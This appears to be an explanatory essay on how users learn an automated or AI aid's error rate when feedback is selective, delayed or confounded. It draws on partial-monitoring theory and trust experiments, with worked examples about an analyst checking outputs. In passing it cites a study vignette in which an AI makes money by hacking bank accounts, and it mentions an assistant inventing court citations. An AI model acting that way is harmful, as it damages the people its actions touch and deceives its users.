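Apple tasting is one of the simplest cases of *partial monitoring*, the study of learners whose feedback depends on what they choose to do. Researchers measure a learner's performance by its regret, which for the analyst is her extra loss compared with someone who knew the assistant's error rates from the start.

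*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) considers tasks with two possible outcomes, such as right and wrong. It shows that, apart from some degenerate cases, the lowest worst-case regret a learner can guarantee over *T* rounds grows in one of only four ways, depending on the available feedback and the losses.

| Class of task | Growth of regret | Effect of four times as many outputs |
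|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | None |
| Easy | √*T* | Regret doubles |
| Hard | *T*^(2/3) | Regret rises about 2.5 times |
| Hopeless | *T* | Regret quadruples |

Apple tasting is an easy task, so this is the result that applies to the choice between checking and accepting. With a good strategy, the analyst's total regret would roughly double between 1,000 and 4,000 outputs, so her average regret per output would roughly halve. No strategy can guarantee faster improvement. Grant and Leslie add that "easy" describes how well a learner can do, and that designing the best strategy may still be difficult.

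The task is easy because a check is useful in itself. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) explains that easy tasks have a property called local observability, which hard ones lack. Roughly, this means that a learner choosing between two competing options can tell which is better from the feedback those options provide. The analyst can do this because checking is one of her two options. The task would be hard if she instead had to choose between using the assistant's figure and working it out from scratch, neither choice showed her whether the assistant was right, and she could find out only from a later audit that repaired nothing. The audit would take effort without improving that figure. Without the audit, the task would be hopeless, and more experience would not help her.

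The 2026 paper also gives an example from current AI systems. A service can answer a question with a weak model or query a strong one, and its operator can learn whether the weak model's answer was correct only by querying the strong model. An operator who used the weak model for nearly everything to save money would have the same problem as the analyst.

### Why rare errors are hard to learn about

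Helmbold and colleagues also worked out how many more mistakes a learner makes when feedback is selective. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result. Suppose that a learner who saw every outcome would make at most *M*₊ needless checks and miss at most *M*₋ errors before finding the right rule for when to check. If only checks reveal the outcome, the expected number of mistakes of both kinds over *T* outputs need not exceed

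*M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋).

The learner can get a bound of this form by also checking a random fraction *q* of the outputs that it would otherwise accept. This adds at most *qT* needless checks. The learner notices only a fraction *q* of its missed errors, so it may miss up to *M*₋/*q* of them before it has learned enough. The sum of these two limits is smallest when *q* = √(*M*₋/*T*). For example, if the learner would miss at most 4 errors with full feedback (*M*₋ = 4) and there are 10,000 outputs, the best rate is 2%, which allows up to 200 extra needless checks and 200 missed errors.

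Missed errors multiply in this way because nothing reveals them. The learner finds out from every check whether it was needed, so the needless checks they would have made anyway do not multiply.

An example from Raman and colleagues, applied here to an aid, shows how much the rarity of errors matters. Suppose the aid fails on one recognisable kind of input, but the user does not know which. A user who sees every outcome can identify it after one mistake. If the user sees outcomes only by checking, the expected number of mistakes in the worst case grows with √*T*, because the user has to keep checking kinds of input that have given no trouble. If the aid instead fails on everything except one kind of input, the user can check everything by default and makes only one needless check before discovering the exception. Selective feedback is therefore a much bigger problem with a mostly reliable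 aid, which people have good reason to accept by default.

These results apply when a needless check and a missed error count as equally bad and some rule perfectly separates right outputs from wrong ones. Raman and colleagues also studied the case where no rule is perfect and found that regret still grows roughly with √*T*.

Random checks are a simple way to achieve such results, but not the only way. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* provides the first widely applicable method that does not use randomness. It reports that all earlier methods did, except on some degenerate tasks.

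Grant and Leslie studied a method called Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a set of error rates at random from its current beliefs and acts as if they were true. After 41 clean checks, the analyst still believes there is a 36% chance that the error rate is above break-even, so she would check the next output with a probability of 36%. Under the simple rule, she would stop checking. After 200 clean checks, her probability of checking would be under 3%, and it would keep falling with more clean checks but never reach zero.

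Grant and Leslie's guarantee also assumes that the relation between an item's features and its chance of being bad stays the same. If the developer keeps updating the aid, a user whose checking rate shrinks towards zero could be unable to notice a decline for a very long time.

### When a user gives up on the aid

A lack of feedback can also preserve distrust. Someone who stops using an aid after a few early errors no longer sees its outputs, so they cannot learn whether those errors were bad luck or whether the aid has since improved.

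Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe how learners repeat what has worked and so stop collecting information about what has not. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They propose that learning itself can produce resistance to change, which people often explain by traits such as risk aversion.

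Suppose people try an aid on five tasks, see every result, and stop using it if it makes two or more mistakes. If the aid is right 90% of the time, about 8% of them stop. They have seen it fail on at least 40% of tasks, and because they no longer use it, they see no later results that could change their minds. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, about 34% keep using it after the first five tasks and soon see more of its mistakes. Over time, people therefore correct an opinion of the aid that was too high, but not one that was too low.

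This can happen even if users don't abandon the aid but only use it less. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extends the argument to learners who choose an option less often when they think it is worse. A manager who gives an assistant fewer tasks after a bad week will learn about it more slowly than one who gives it more tasks after a good week, so an opinion that is too low lasts longer than one that is too high.

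This is the reverse of the analyst's situation, where too high an opinion of the aid lasted. The difference depends on whether users see the results. People who see the result of every output they use will discover that they have trusted an aid too much, but may never discover that they have trusted it too little. People who never see the results can keep trusting it too much or too little.

Someone who has dropped an aid still sees the results of their own work, and these can make the decision to drop it look right. In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed a model of how positive and negative feedback builds and maintains people's confidence in their own judgement, even when that judgement is poor. One reason is that people often see only the outcomes of the options they chose. For example, suppose a loan officer stops using a scoring tool and picks borrowers by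 instinct. If 90% of applicants would repay, about 90% of her borrowers will repay even if she chooses at random. She sees mostly successes and never learns whether the tool would have done better.

### Evidence for lasting distrust

The clearest experimental evidence is about trust in other people. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of strangers and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in an economic game. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 people took part, each with €7.50 at stake. Participants greatly underestimated how many strangers were trustworthy, even when paid to estimate accurately.

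Some participants learned whether each stranger was trustworthy even when they had chosen not to trust them. Others learned this only after trusting the stranger, as usually happens in everyday life, and a third group never learned it. Those who always received feedback became less cynical than the other two groups. People who received feedback only after trusting someone ended up too pessimistic, even though the feedback was accurate.

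Fetchenhauer and colleagues discuss another possible explanation for this pessimism in work described by Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*. People may underestimate others because misplaced trust is a harmful mistake, so it is "better safe than sorry". Both explanations could be true, since caution could make people pessimistic at first and missing feedback could keep them that way. But caution alone would not explain why full feedback helped. The results may not fully apply to machines. Jones and colleagues' participants relied heavily on AI advisors at first, so lasting distrust of an AI assistant probably requires some bad early experiences.

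In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid gave recommendations, but participants got no feedback on whether they or the aid were right. For one group, the aid started at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and improved in steps to 100% over 300 trials. Their trust kept falling, even when the aid had become perfect. The Dalhousie University researchers suggest that these participants soon decided the recommendations were not worth considering. If they then stopped assessing the aid, they could not have known it was improving. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% and trust rose as it improved, which fits the idea that people need a reason to keep paying attention.

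Two later experiments with similar tasks make this explanation less certain. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people to give their own answer before seeing the aid's. People again got no feedback, and their trust stayed flat whether the aid was improving or getting worse. But when the aid disagreed with them, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined. These trends were small and neither was clear on its own, but the difference between the groups was clear. People seem to have noticed something about the aid's accuracy, perhaps by comparing its answers with their own, without changing how much they said they trusted it.

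Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, supplied the missing feedback by showing 80 participants the correct answer after every trial. Participants' trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy as it rose or fell. Those who had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who had started with a useless one. Missing feedback therefore cannot be the only reason distrust lasts, since first impressions persisted here even with feedback.

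Participants in all three studies also saw a recommendation on every trial, whether they wanted one or not. Someone who has uninstalled an assistant sees none of its answers, so they are even less likely to notice that it has improved.

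## Delayed outcomes

People can still learn how reliable an aid is from outcomes that arrive late, but by then they have relied on it many more times. Suppose an analyst accepts 20 outputs every day and learns whether each one was right 90 days later. She accepts 1,800 outputs before she sees the first result. If 2% of them are wrong, she has already accepted 36 errors.

She lost 108 hours to those errors, at three hours each. Checking all 1,800 outputs, at three minutes each, would have taken 90 hours. The difference is small because 2% is only just above the break-even error rate of 1.7%. At an error rate of 5%, she would lose 270 hours before the first result, three times as long as the checks would take.

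The number of outputs at risk depends on both the delay and how often someone uses the aid. A person who used it once a month would have accepted only three outputs in the same 90 days.

If the aid never changed, the delay would only postpone the analyst's first results. From day 91, she would receive 20 results a day, as many as if she had seen every outcome immediately. But she could still misjudge the error rate. By the end of day 100, she has accepted 2,000 outputs and heard about roughly four errors, which looks like a rate of 0.2%. Only the first 200 outputs are old enough to have results, however, so the correct rate is about four in 200, or 2%. The difference matters because checking would be worthwhile at 2% but not at 0.2%.

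### Why late results teach less

Delay also makes each result less informative, partly because people forget the case. After 90 days and 1,800 other outputs, the analyst may not remember what she asked for or why the answer looked right. She learns that the aid made a mistake but not which warning sign she missed. A saved copy of the request and the output would help.

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) cites educational research in which delayed feedback seemed to work better than immediate feedback for long-term retention, partly because it spaces out the information. But estimating how often an aid is wrong is a different task from remembering what one has learned, and spacing may not help with it.

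Delay also gives other causes time to affect the outcome. Within three months, a colleague may have edited the report or the client may have changed its plans, which makes it harder to tell how much the aid contributed to the result.

The developer may also have updated the aid, so the result describes an older version. If the developer replaces the aid every 120 days, the analyst gets no results for the current version until its last 30 days. If the developer replaces it every 60 days, every result she gets is for a version she no longer uses. Old results may still be useful if the versions are similar, but she has to judge how similar they are.

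Updates can lead to too much reliance or too little. If a new version is worse, the analyst will keep seeing results from the better one for 90 days. If a new version fixes every error, she will still receive about 36 reports of the old version's errors, and she may give up on the aid just after it has become reliable.

### Delay in business decisions

Much of the research on delay concerns simulated business decisions. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989), Ernst Diehl of MIT asked students to manage a simulated inventory over 30 periods by adjusting production as sales changed. Their production decisions also affected sales, either immediately or two or four periods later. Diehl scored them by dividing the lowest possible cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. The average was about 0.55 with no delay or a two-period delay, and about 0.53 with a four-period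 delay. Diehl found no effect of delay, although students did worse when their decisions had a stronger effect on sales.

Only nine students completed the experiment, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Diehl also told them the length of the delay in each trial, which users of an automated aid often don't know.

*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, cites several other studies that found delays make decisions worse, including Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995). It then uses a simulation to examine how delay interferes with learning. In the simulation, a plant manager divides workers' time between production, maintenance and process improvement. Time spent on production raises output almost immediately, maintenance takes longer to have an effect, and process improvement takes the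 longest.

To learn from today's output, the manager has to match it with the earlier decisions that produced it. If an activity takes time *T* to affect output, the manager should credit today's output to the time spent on that activity a time *T* earlier. The simulated manager instead uses an estimate of the delay, *τ*, which may be wrong.

*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009) tested four learning rules. The simplest repeated what had worked before, and the most sophisticated used statistical regression and was given the mathematical form of the relationship between activities and output. All four reliably found the best allocation when the manager judged the delays correctly. When the manager misjudged them, learning was much slower, and in many cases the manager kept changing the allocation without finding the best one or settled on a worse one. In the earlier paper, the manager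 could even come to believe a poor allocation was the best available. The task was otherwise easy, with a single best allocation that never changed. Because the learners were simulated, the results show that misjudging a delay can prevent learning, but not how often people misjudge one.

The same problem could mislead the analyst. Suppose careful instructions would prevent all of the aid's errors, but she writes them only in some quarters. She doesn't check the outputs, and errors surface one quarter later.

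| Quarter | Careful instructions? | Errors made | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | No | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 36 |

If she compares her instructions with the errors reported in the same quarter, careful instructions appear to cause errors. She could create this pattern just by reacting to the reports. When errors are reported, she writes better instructions, but the reports keep coming, so she gives up. Few errors are reported the next quarter, which seems to confirm that the instructions were a waste of time.

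In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) studied people in two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays led both experienced managers and other participants to choose strategies with quick returns, even when these were worse overall. Delay and uncertainty could also make people stick with the strategy they had favoured at the start. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs and did worse than the other participants when the firm did not work as they expected.

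If people treat automated aids in the same way, delay should make skipping checks more tempting, because skipping one saves three minutes now and any loss comes later. Delay should also preserve first impressions of an aid, good or bad. Experienced professionals might be especially slow to change their minds about an aid that works differently than they expect.

Computer simulations in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* suggest that the complexity of learning grows exponentially with the length of the delay. In these simulations, actions change an organisation's resources and capabilities, which affect its performance later. Ten yes-or-no decisions can combine in 1,024 ways, any of which might have produced a given result. The analyst's problem is simpler if each output succeeds or fails separately, because she can match each result to one output if she has kept a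 record.

### Delay in the use of automated aids

Few experiments vary how long people wait to learn whether an automated aid was right. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) is about a different delay, the time people wait for an AI, robot or human partner to act. The user of a slow assistant can still find out immediately, once it answers, whether the answer is right.

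*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examined how the outcome of one game affected participants' strategy in the next when they played with several AI advisors. After each game, participants rated their trust in each advisor and described situations where they thought it had given bad advice. They therefore had to work out which advisor was responsible for a poor result, as well as cope with delayed feedback.

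In a longer study, Fer and colleagues asked 53 volunteers to look for soldiers in images over five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, participants judged 30 images, saw an AI recommendation for each one and then made a final decision. The day after each session, everyone saw how they ranked against other participants. One group also saw scores for their initial judgments, the AI's recommendations and their final decisions. A second group also saw the correct answers for six images, along with the AI's explanations, while a third saw only the ranking.

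The researchers used these data to predict participants' trust ratings on a seven-point scale. Their best model explained about 70% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.65 points. Leaving out participants' initial trust reduced the explained variation by 18 percentage points, compared with nine for their identity and only two for the type of feedback. Since the model relied partly on knowing who each participant was, its accuracy doesn't show how well it would predict a new person's trust.

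The experiment also doesn't show how delay affected trust, because everyone waited until the next day for feedback and no group got it immediately. The delay also put few decisions at risk, because participants made none between the end of a session and the feedback. They never relied on the AI for more than 30 images before hearing how they had done. The analyst with a 90-day delay accepts 60 times as many outputs before her first result.

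Delays like this are normal in some jobs. Fer and colleagues point out that military users often can't find out during a mission whether the AI was right, but they could review its decisions in the debriefing afterwards.

### When immediate feedback is not enough

In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each of 300 trials, but their stated trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy. They had a reason to pay attention, because they earned more for accurate answers. The result suggests that delay isn't the main reason people have trouble judging an aid.

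The aid's accuracy changed by ten percentage points every 50 trials, and participants rated their trust every ten trials. When accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the aid made about one extra mistake between ratings, which would be easy to overlook. But trust stayed flat over the whole experiment, which is harder to explain because the aid began with no mistakes and ended up wrong half the time.

Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that people kept relying on it. The pattern was stronger among those who had started with a perfect aid, so they may have relied on it more throughout. But it doesn't show whether anyone adjusted their reliance, because accuracy would change with the aid's even if reliance stayed the same. For example, someone who keeps following the aid on 80% of trials, and whose own judgement is right 60% of the time on the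 rest, would be 92% accurate when the aid is perfect and 52% accurate when it is guessing and right half the time.

Every participant received feedback, so the experiment also can't show how they would have behaved without it. Outcomes do seem to influence behaviour in other tasks. Seeing outcomes led participants in Ahn and colleagues' study to give the AI's predictions more weight. Ahn and colleagues measured behaviour, while Holland and Neyedli asked people how much they trusted the aid. Immediate feedback may therefore change how people use an aid's advice without much changing the trust they report.

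### Code and court citations

A programmer sees a failed test as soon as she runs it, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, until an attacker finds it. Suppose she accepts 20 pieces of code a day from an AI assistant. All of them pass their tests, but 2% contain a security flaw that comes to light after 90 days. By the end of day 90, she has seen 1,800 pieces pass and hasn't heard of any flaws, although 36 of those pieces contain one.

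Code that passes these tests may still be insecure, just as the program that compiles may still miscalculate a tax bill. The passes may be some evidence of security, since an assistant that often failed simple tests might well write insecure code too. But if nearly everything passes, she will learn very little about security from another hundred passes. She will learn even less if the assistant runs the tests itself and keeps revising the code until it passes.

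She can learn about the flaws without waiting for an attack. If a reviewer who could spot every flaw checked 100 randomly chosen pieces of code, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one flaw. Real reviewers miss some, but their reviews could still provide evidence about security months before an attack would.

A fabricated court citation may also take weeks to be discovered, but it is much easier to learn from. Suppose a lawyer files a document citing a case that an AI assistant invented, and the opposing lawyer later finds that the case doesn't exist. The document preserves the citation, so nobody has to remember it. Later events couldn't have made a real case disappear, so the citation must have been false when it was filed. If the lawyer kept the assistant's answer, she can also confirm that the citation came from the assistant.

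The delay still matters, because she may have filed other documents with invented cases in the meantime. Now that she knows what to look for, she can go back through them. She might be unsure whether the latest version of the assistant makes the same mistake, but she can check by looking up its next citation before she files it, which takes a few minutes.

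## Outcomes that cannot be traced to the aid

Most results, unlike an invented court citation, have several possible causes, especially when they come late. Suppose the analyst recommends investments based partly on figures her AI assistant took from companies' accounts. An investment may lose money because a figure was wrong, a competitor cut its prices, or her manager bought too late. It may also make money even though a figure was wrong.

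Other people's corrections can hide errors too. In the student-advising scenario from *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an advisor misses an invalid course choice, but the error never reaches the final schedule. A student who saw only the schedule could not tell whether the advisor had been careful.

When an investment fails, the analyst can ask whether the assistant caused the loss, meaning whether a correct figure would have led to a better result. If the figure was wrong, she can also ask why. The assistant may have misread a table, or the company may have published a wrong number that any reader would have copied. The first answer shows how much the error cost, and the second helps her judge whether it will happen again.

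### How many results it takes

Suppose her investments succeed 70% of the time when the assistant's figure is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the overall success rate is

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 60% = 69.5%.

With one that is right only 80% of the time, it is

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 60% = 68%.

The second assistant makes four times as many errors, but the success rate is only 1.5 percentage points lower. Out of 1,000 investments, she could expect these results:

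| Assistant | Right figure, success | Right figure, failure | Wrong figure, success | Wrong figure, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 665 | 285 | 30 | 20 |
| Right 80% of the time | 560 | 240 | 120 | 80 |

Suppose she assumes that an assistant is right 80% of the time and wants to find out whether it is really right 95% of the time. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of results she needs is roughly

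*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the rate she assumes and *p*₁ is the rate she hopes to detect. If she sees only whether investments succeed, the rates are 68% and 69.5%, and she needs about 7,500 results. At 20 a day, that would take 375 working days. If she can see whether each figure was right, the rates are 80% and 95%, and she needs about 40 results, or two days' worth.

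Even 7,500 results would be enough only if she already knew the 70% and 60% success rates. If she didn't and had to compare two assistants directly, she would need about 15,000 results from each. A rising market could also lift her success rate by 1.5 points, the same change she would see if the assistant improved from 80% to 95%. Collecting more results in the same market would not help her distinguish the two causes.

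She learns very little from the result of a single investment. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, a failed investment raises the chance that the assistant's figure was wrong from 20% to 25%, and a successful one lowers it to about 18%. She could find out for certain in a few minutes by looking at the accounts.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision as worse when it happens to turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) found it in people's judgements of medical decisions and gambles. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested whether it also affects trust in an automated aid.

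In one experiment, 75 adults looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials, choosing which of two pictures they had seen before. After their first choice, an aid recommended one of the pictures, and they could change their answer. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Because each trial had only two pictures, they could also work out whether the aid had been right.

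| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Wrong advice reduced trust by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer because of it, but by 3.7 when they kept their answer, even though the aid made the same kind of mistake in both cases. The comparison isn't perfect, because participants decided for themselves when to switch. They may have switched more often when they trusted the aid more, in which case they had more trust to lose.

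When the aid's advice was correct, the final result made no clear difference to trust. Yang and colleagues suggest that self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame something else for failure, led people to give the aid too little credit for correcting their wrong answers. But participants did give it some credit, since the aid gained more trust when it corrected a wrong answer than when it agreed with a right one.

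Errors also changed trust about three times as much as correct advice did, which is not necessarily an overreaction. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives four correct recommendations for every wrong one, so an error has to lower trust four times as much as a success raises it just to keep trust level. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for one that was right 90% of the time. People's trust therefore reflected the aids' accuracy reasonably well when that accuracy stayed constant and they could see every error.

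Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. They tentatively suggest that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but nobody can properly be held responsible. Blame and trust are different judgements, however, so someone might excuse an agent but still stop using it.

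### When the aid confirms a mistake

Errors are especially hard to notice when the user and the aid make the same one. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pharmacist who fills a bottle with the wrong medicine. An AI system then scans the bottle and misidentifies the contents. The system still raises an alarm if it names another wrong medicine, but it gives the pharmacist a green light if it names the prescribed one, which the paper calls incorrect reassurance.

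They tested this with 35 students, who had to find a rotated version of an object among five images. An AI then identified the object in the image each student had chosen, and the student decided whether the choice had been right. When both the student and the AI had made a mistake, the kind of mistake the AI made mattered a great deal:

| AI's mistake | Correct final decisions | Time to decide | Change in trust |
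|---|---|---|---|
| It named another wrong object | 62.7% | 4.8 seconds | −0.8 |
| It named the object the student was looking for | 24.2% | 3.3 seconds | −7.0 |

Incorrect reassurance made students decide faster and miss far more of their own mistakes. It also reduced their trust more, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's text gives 8.98 points, while the averages work out to 6.2.

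Kim and colleagues see this larger loss of trust as outcome bias, but it is reasonable to penalise the AI more for a mistake that is worse for anyone using it as a check. An AI that names the object students are looking for confirms their wrong choice, whereas one that names another wrong object still correctly signals that their choice doesn't match.

The students saw the correct answer straight after each decision, but a pharmacist might never learn it. If the patient became ill, people might blame the original disease or another medicine, and the AI's approval would make a pharmacy mix-up seem less likely.

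Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the expert's final estimate tended to be closer to the AI's, and the expert tended to feel more confident. An expert who repeated the first estimate would also finish close to the AI's, so the increase in confidence is better evidence that the agreement had an effect. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI overall but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, seemed to weaken the effect of agreement.

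Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost no physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and these cases accounted for two-thirds of all errors in the study. This figure doesn't show how many errors the AI caused, because the physicians had already made these mistakes and many would probably have stuck to them without the AI. Finding out would require a comparison with similar physicians who made the same mistakes but received no confirmation.

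### Why the aid was wrong

An automated weather forecaster can be wrong because the weather is unpredictable or because its calculations are faulty. Only faulty calculations are a reason to repair it, and users might more easily forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Short (2026) compared the two kinds of error in separate experiments.

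Students decided whether to close a school, which was supposed to close if at least six inches of snow fell. Each student made ten decisions with each of two fictional forecasters. One forecaster gave only a snowfall prediction, and the other also showed raw data on temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction. Both forecasters' predictions pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% of the time for others.

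In the first experiment, with 208 students, the raw data always matched the forecast, so students could not use the data to spot an error. In the second, with 163 students, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so a student who understood the data could notice when the forecaster had miscalculated.

Short expected the raw data to help more in the second experiment, but most differences between the experiments were too small to distinguish from chance. These included differences in how often students followed the forecasts and how accurate their decisions were. Students trusted the forecasters less overall at the end of the second experiment, but not in the way Short predicted.

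In the second experiment, students followed forecasts less often when they could see the raw data, but their decisions were no more accurate. They presumably rejected some good forecasts along with the bad ones. In the first experiment, the raw data made decisions less accurate. Several students found the data confusing, which may be why it didn't help.

Without the raw data, both kinds of error looked the same, since in either case the forecaster might predict four inches and six would fall. The experiments therefore don't show that people are indifferent to why an aid is wrong. Short also didn't randomly assign students to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A fairer test would make the reason for each error obvious, which raises the separate problem of how to explain errors to users.

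The students did see every outcome, which helped them judge how often the forecasters were wrong. Those with 70% reliable forecasters estimated the error rate at about 32%, close to the true 30%. Those with 90% reliable forecasters estimated it at 16% to 18%, above the true 10%.

They also followed the less reliable forecasters, which were right 70% of the time, on 82% to 85% of occasions. Short considers this too often, but people with no better information should follow such a forecaster every time, which would make 70% of their decisions right. If they followed it on a random 70% of occasions and did the opposite on the rest, only 58% would be right.

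Under the school's six-inch rule, a correct decision can also hide a forecasting error. If the forecaster predicts three inches and five fall, the school rightly stays open. If the forecaster predicts four and six fall, the school stays open when it should have closed. Both forecasts are two inches too low, but a head teacher who checked only whether the decision was right would notice just the second error.

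### Credit and blame

Users also have to decide how much of a result they caused themselves. *Users taking the blame?* reviews evidence that users show a self-serving bias with technology, taking credit for successes and blaming the technology for failures.

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) studied how 342 students explained their right and wrong answers. The students were in three groups, two of which could consult ChatGPT. After learning whether each answer was right, they rated how far the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task, each on a seven-point scale. Ren calculated how much more they credited themselves than the AI and the task for correct answers, and how much more they blamed the AI and the task than themselves for wrong ones. The average of these two differences was 0.42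 points with ordinary use of ChatGPT and 0.21 points when students first had to answer questions about their reasoning, such as what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation.

Both averages are small on a scale from −6 to 6. The measure also counts some accurate judgements as bias. ChatGPT's final recommendation was wrong a third of the time, so students who gave a wrong answer because of it had good reason to blame ChatGPT.

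Blaming the aid for every bad result can still be very misleading. If the analyst did this for 1,000 investments, she would count 305 errors by the assistant that is right 95% of the time and 320 by the one that is right 80%, when the true numbers are 50 and 200. She would think both assistants were poor and nearly equal, and might give up an excellent one. If she instead blamed the market for every failure, she would never suspect either assistant.

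People's sense of responsibility also seems to depend on whether they had a choice. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, participants claimed more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones when they had chosen what to do, alone or with others. When they had no choice, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

People may still hold someone responsible for an outcome she had little control over. Suppose an employer asks a reviewer to approve 60 AI outputs an hour, but a proper check takes three minutes, so she can check at most 20. Her name is also on the approvals for the other 40. If one of those outputs is wrong, her employer may conclude that she was careless and replace her, which would not change the AI's error rate or the pace of the work.

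Studies of blame have mixed results. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) asked 323 people about a human expert and an AI assistant. An error by the expert clearly lowered trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. The study did not test whether the two effects differed. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

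These results are compatible, because the expert made the mistake in the first study and the AI chose the harmful method in the second. Participants mostly blamed whichever one the story described as acting badly. In real work, people have no such story and may rely on appearances, which are poor evidence of whether an agent made the mistake. *Who Is to Blame?* cites research by Serenko in which users held a virtual agent more responsible when it looked more autonomous.

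### Judging an aid by results alone

The analyst's employer might object that it matters little whether every figure was right if her investments do well. This is partly true, because an accurate aid isn't worth much if it doesn't improve decisions. Replacing an assistant that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time would raise her success rate by only 1.5 points, which may not justify a much higher price.

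A large organisation could also measure results reliably. If 500 analysts each made 20 recommendations a day and the employer randomly assigned one of two assistants to each recommendation, three days' work would eventually produce 15,000 results for each assistant. The market would affect both sets of results about equally. A single analyst would need 1,500 working days to collect as many.

She also has to decide what to do with the next output, and individual results are a poor guide. Ahn and colleagues found that when following an AI had made someone's prediction worse, their next prediction tended to be less accurate too. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people who react to a single bad result can lose some of the benefit of a good aid.

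She also doesn't need to trace any particular failure to the assistant for checking to be worthwhile. Suppose a failed investment loses her the equivalent of 30 hours of work. A wrong figure raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, so it loses her three hours on average. If a check takes three minutes, the break-even error rate is again 1.7%. She should therefore check either assistant's figures every time, even though 60% of investments based on wrong figures succeed.

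If a failed investment lost her only three hours, a wrong figure would lose her 18 minutes on average, and checking would break even at an error rate of about 17%. She should then check every figure from the assistant that is wrong 20% of the time, but not from the one that is wrong 5% of the time, so she would need to know which one she had. She might not learn this from her investment results for more than a year, but she could probably find out by checking about 40 figures, which would take two hours.

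## Why checking fades when errors are rare

Most checks of a good aid find no error. If the analyst's assistant is wrong 2% of the time, she catches one error in every 50 checks on average. At three minutes each, those 50 checks take two and a half hours, and catching the error saves her three hours. Checking is worthwhile overall, but she loses three minutes on each of the other 49 checks.

When an automated aid rarely makes errors, people often check it less over time. At least four processes could be responsible, and they are easy to confuse because they all reduce checking.

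| Process | What changes | Does she misjudge the error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | Her estimate of the error rate falls as clean checks build up | Only through bad luck |
| Reliance on small samples | She judges by a handful of recent cases | Usually too low, sometimes far too high |
| Extinction | Checking seldom brings a reward, so she does it less | Not necessarily |
| Habituation | She notices a repeated reminder to check less and less | Not necessarily |

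Asking her how often the assistant is wrong would help to separate them. If she answers "about one time in 50" but has stopped checking, a wrong estimate isn't the reason.

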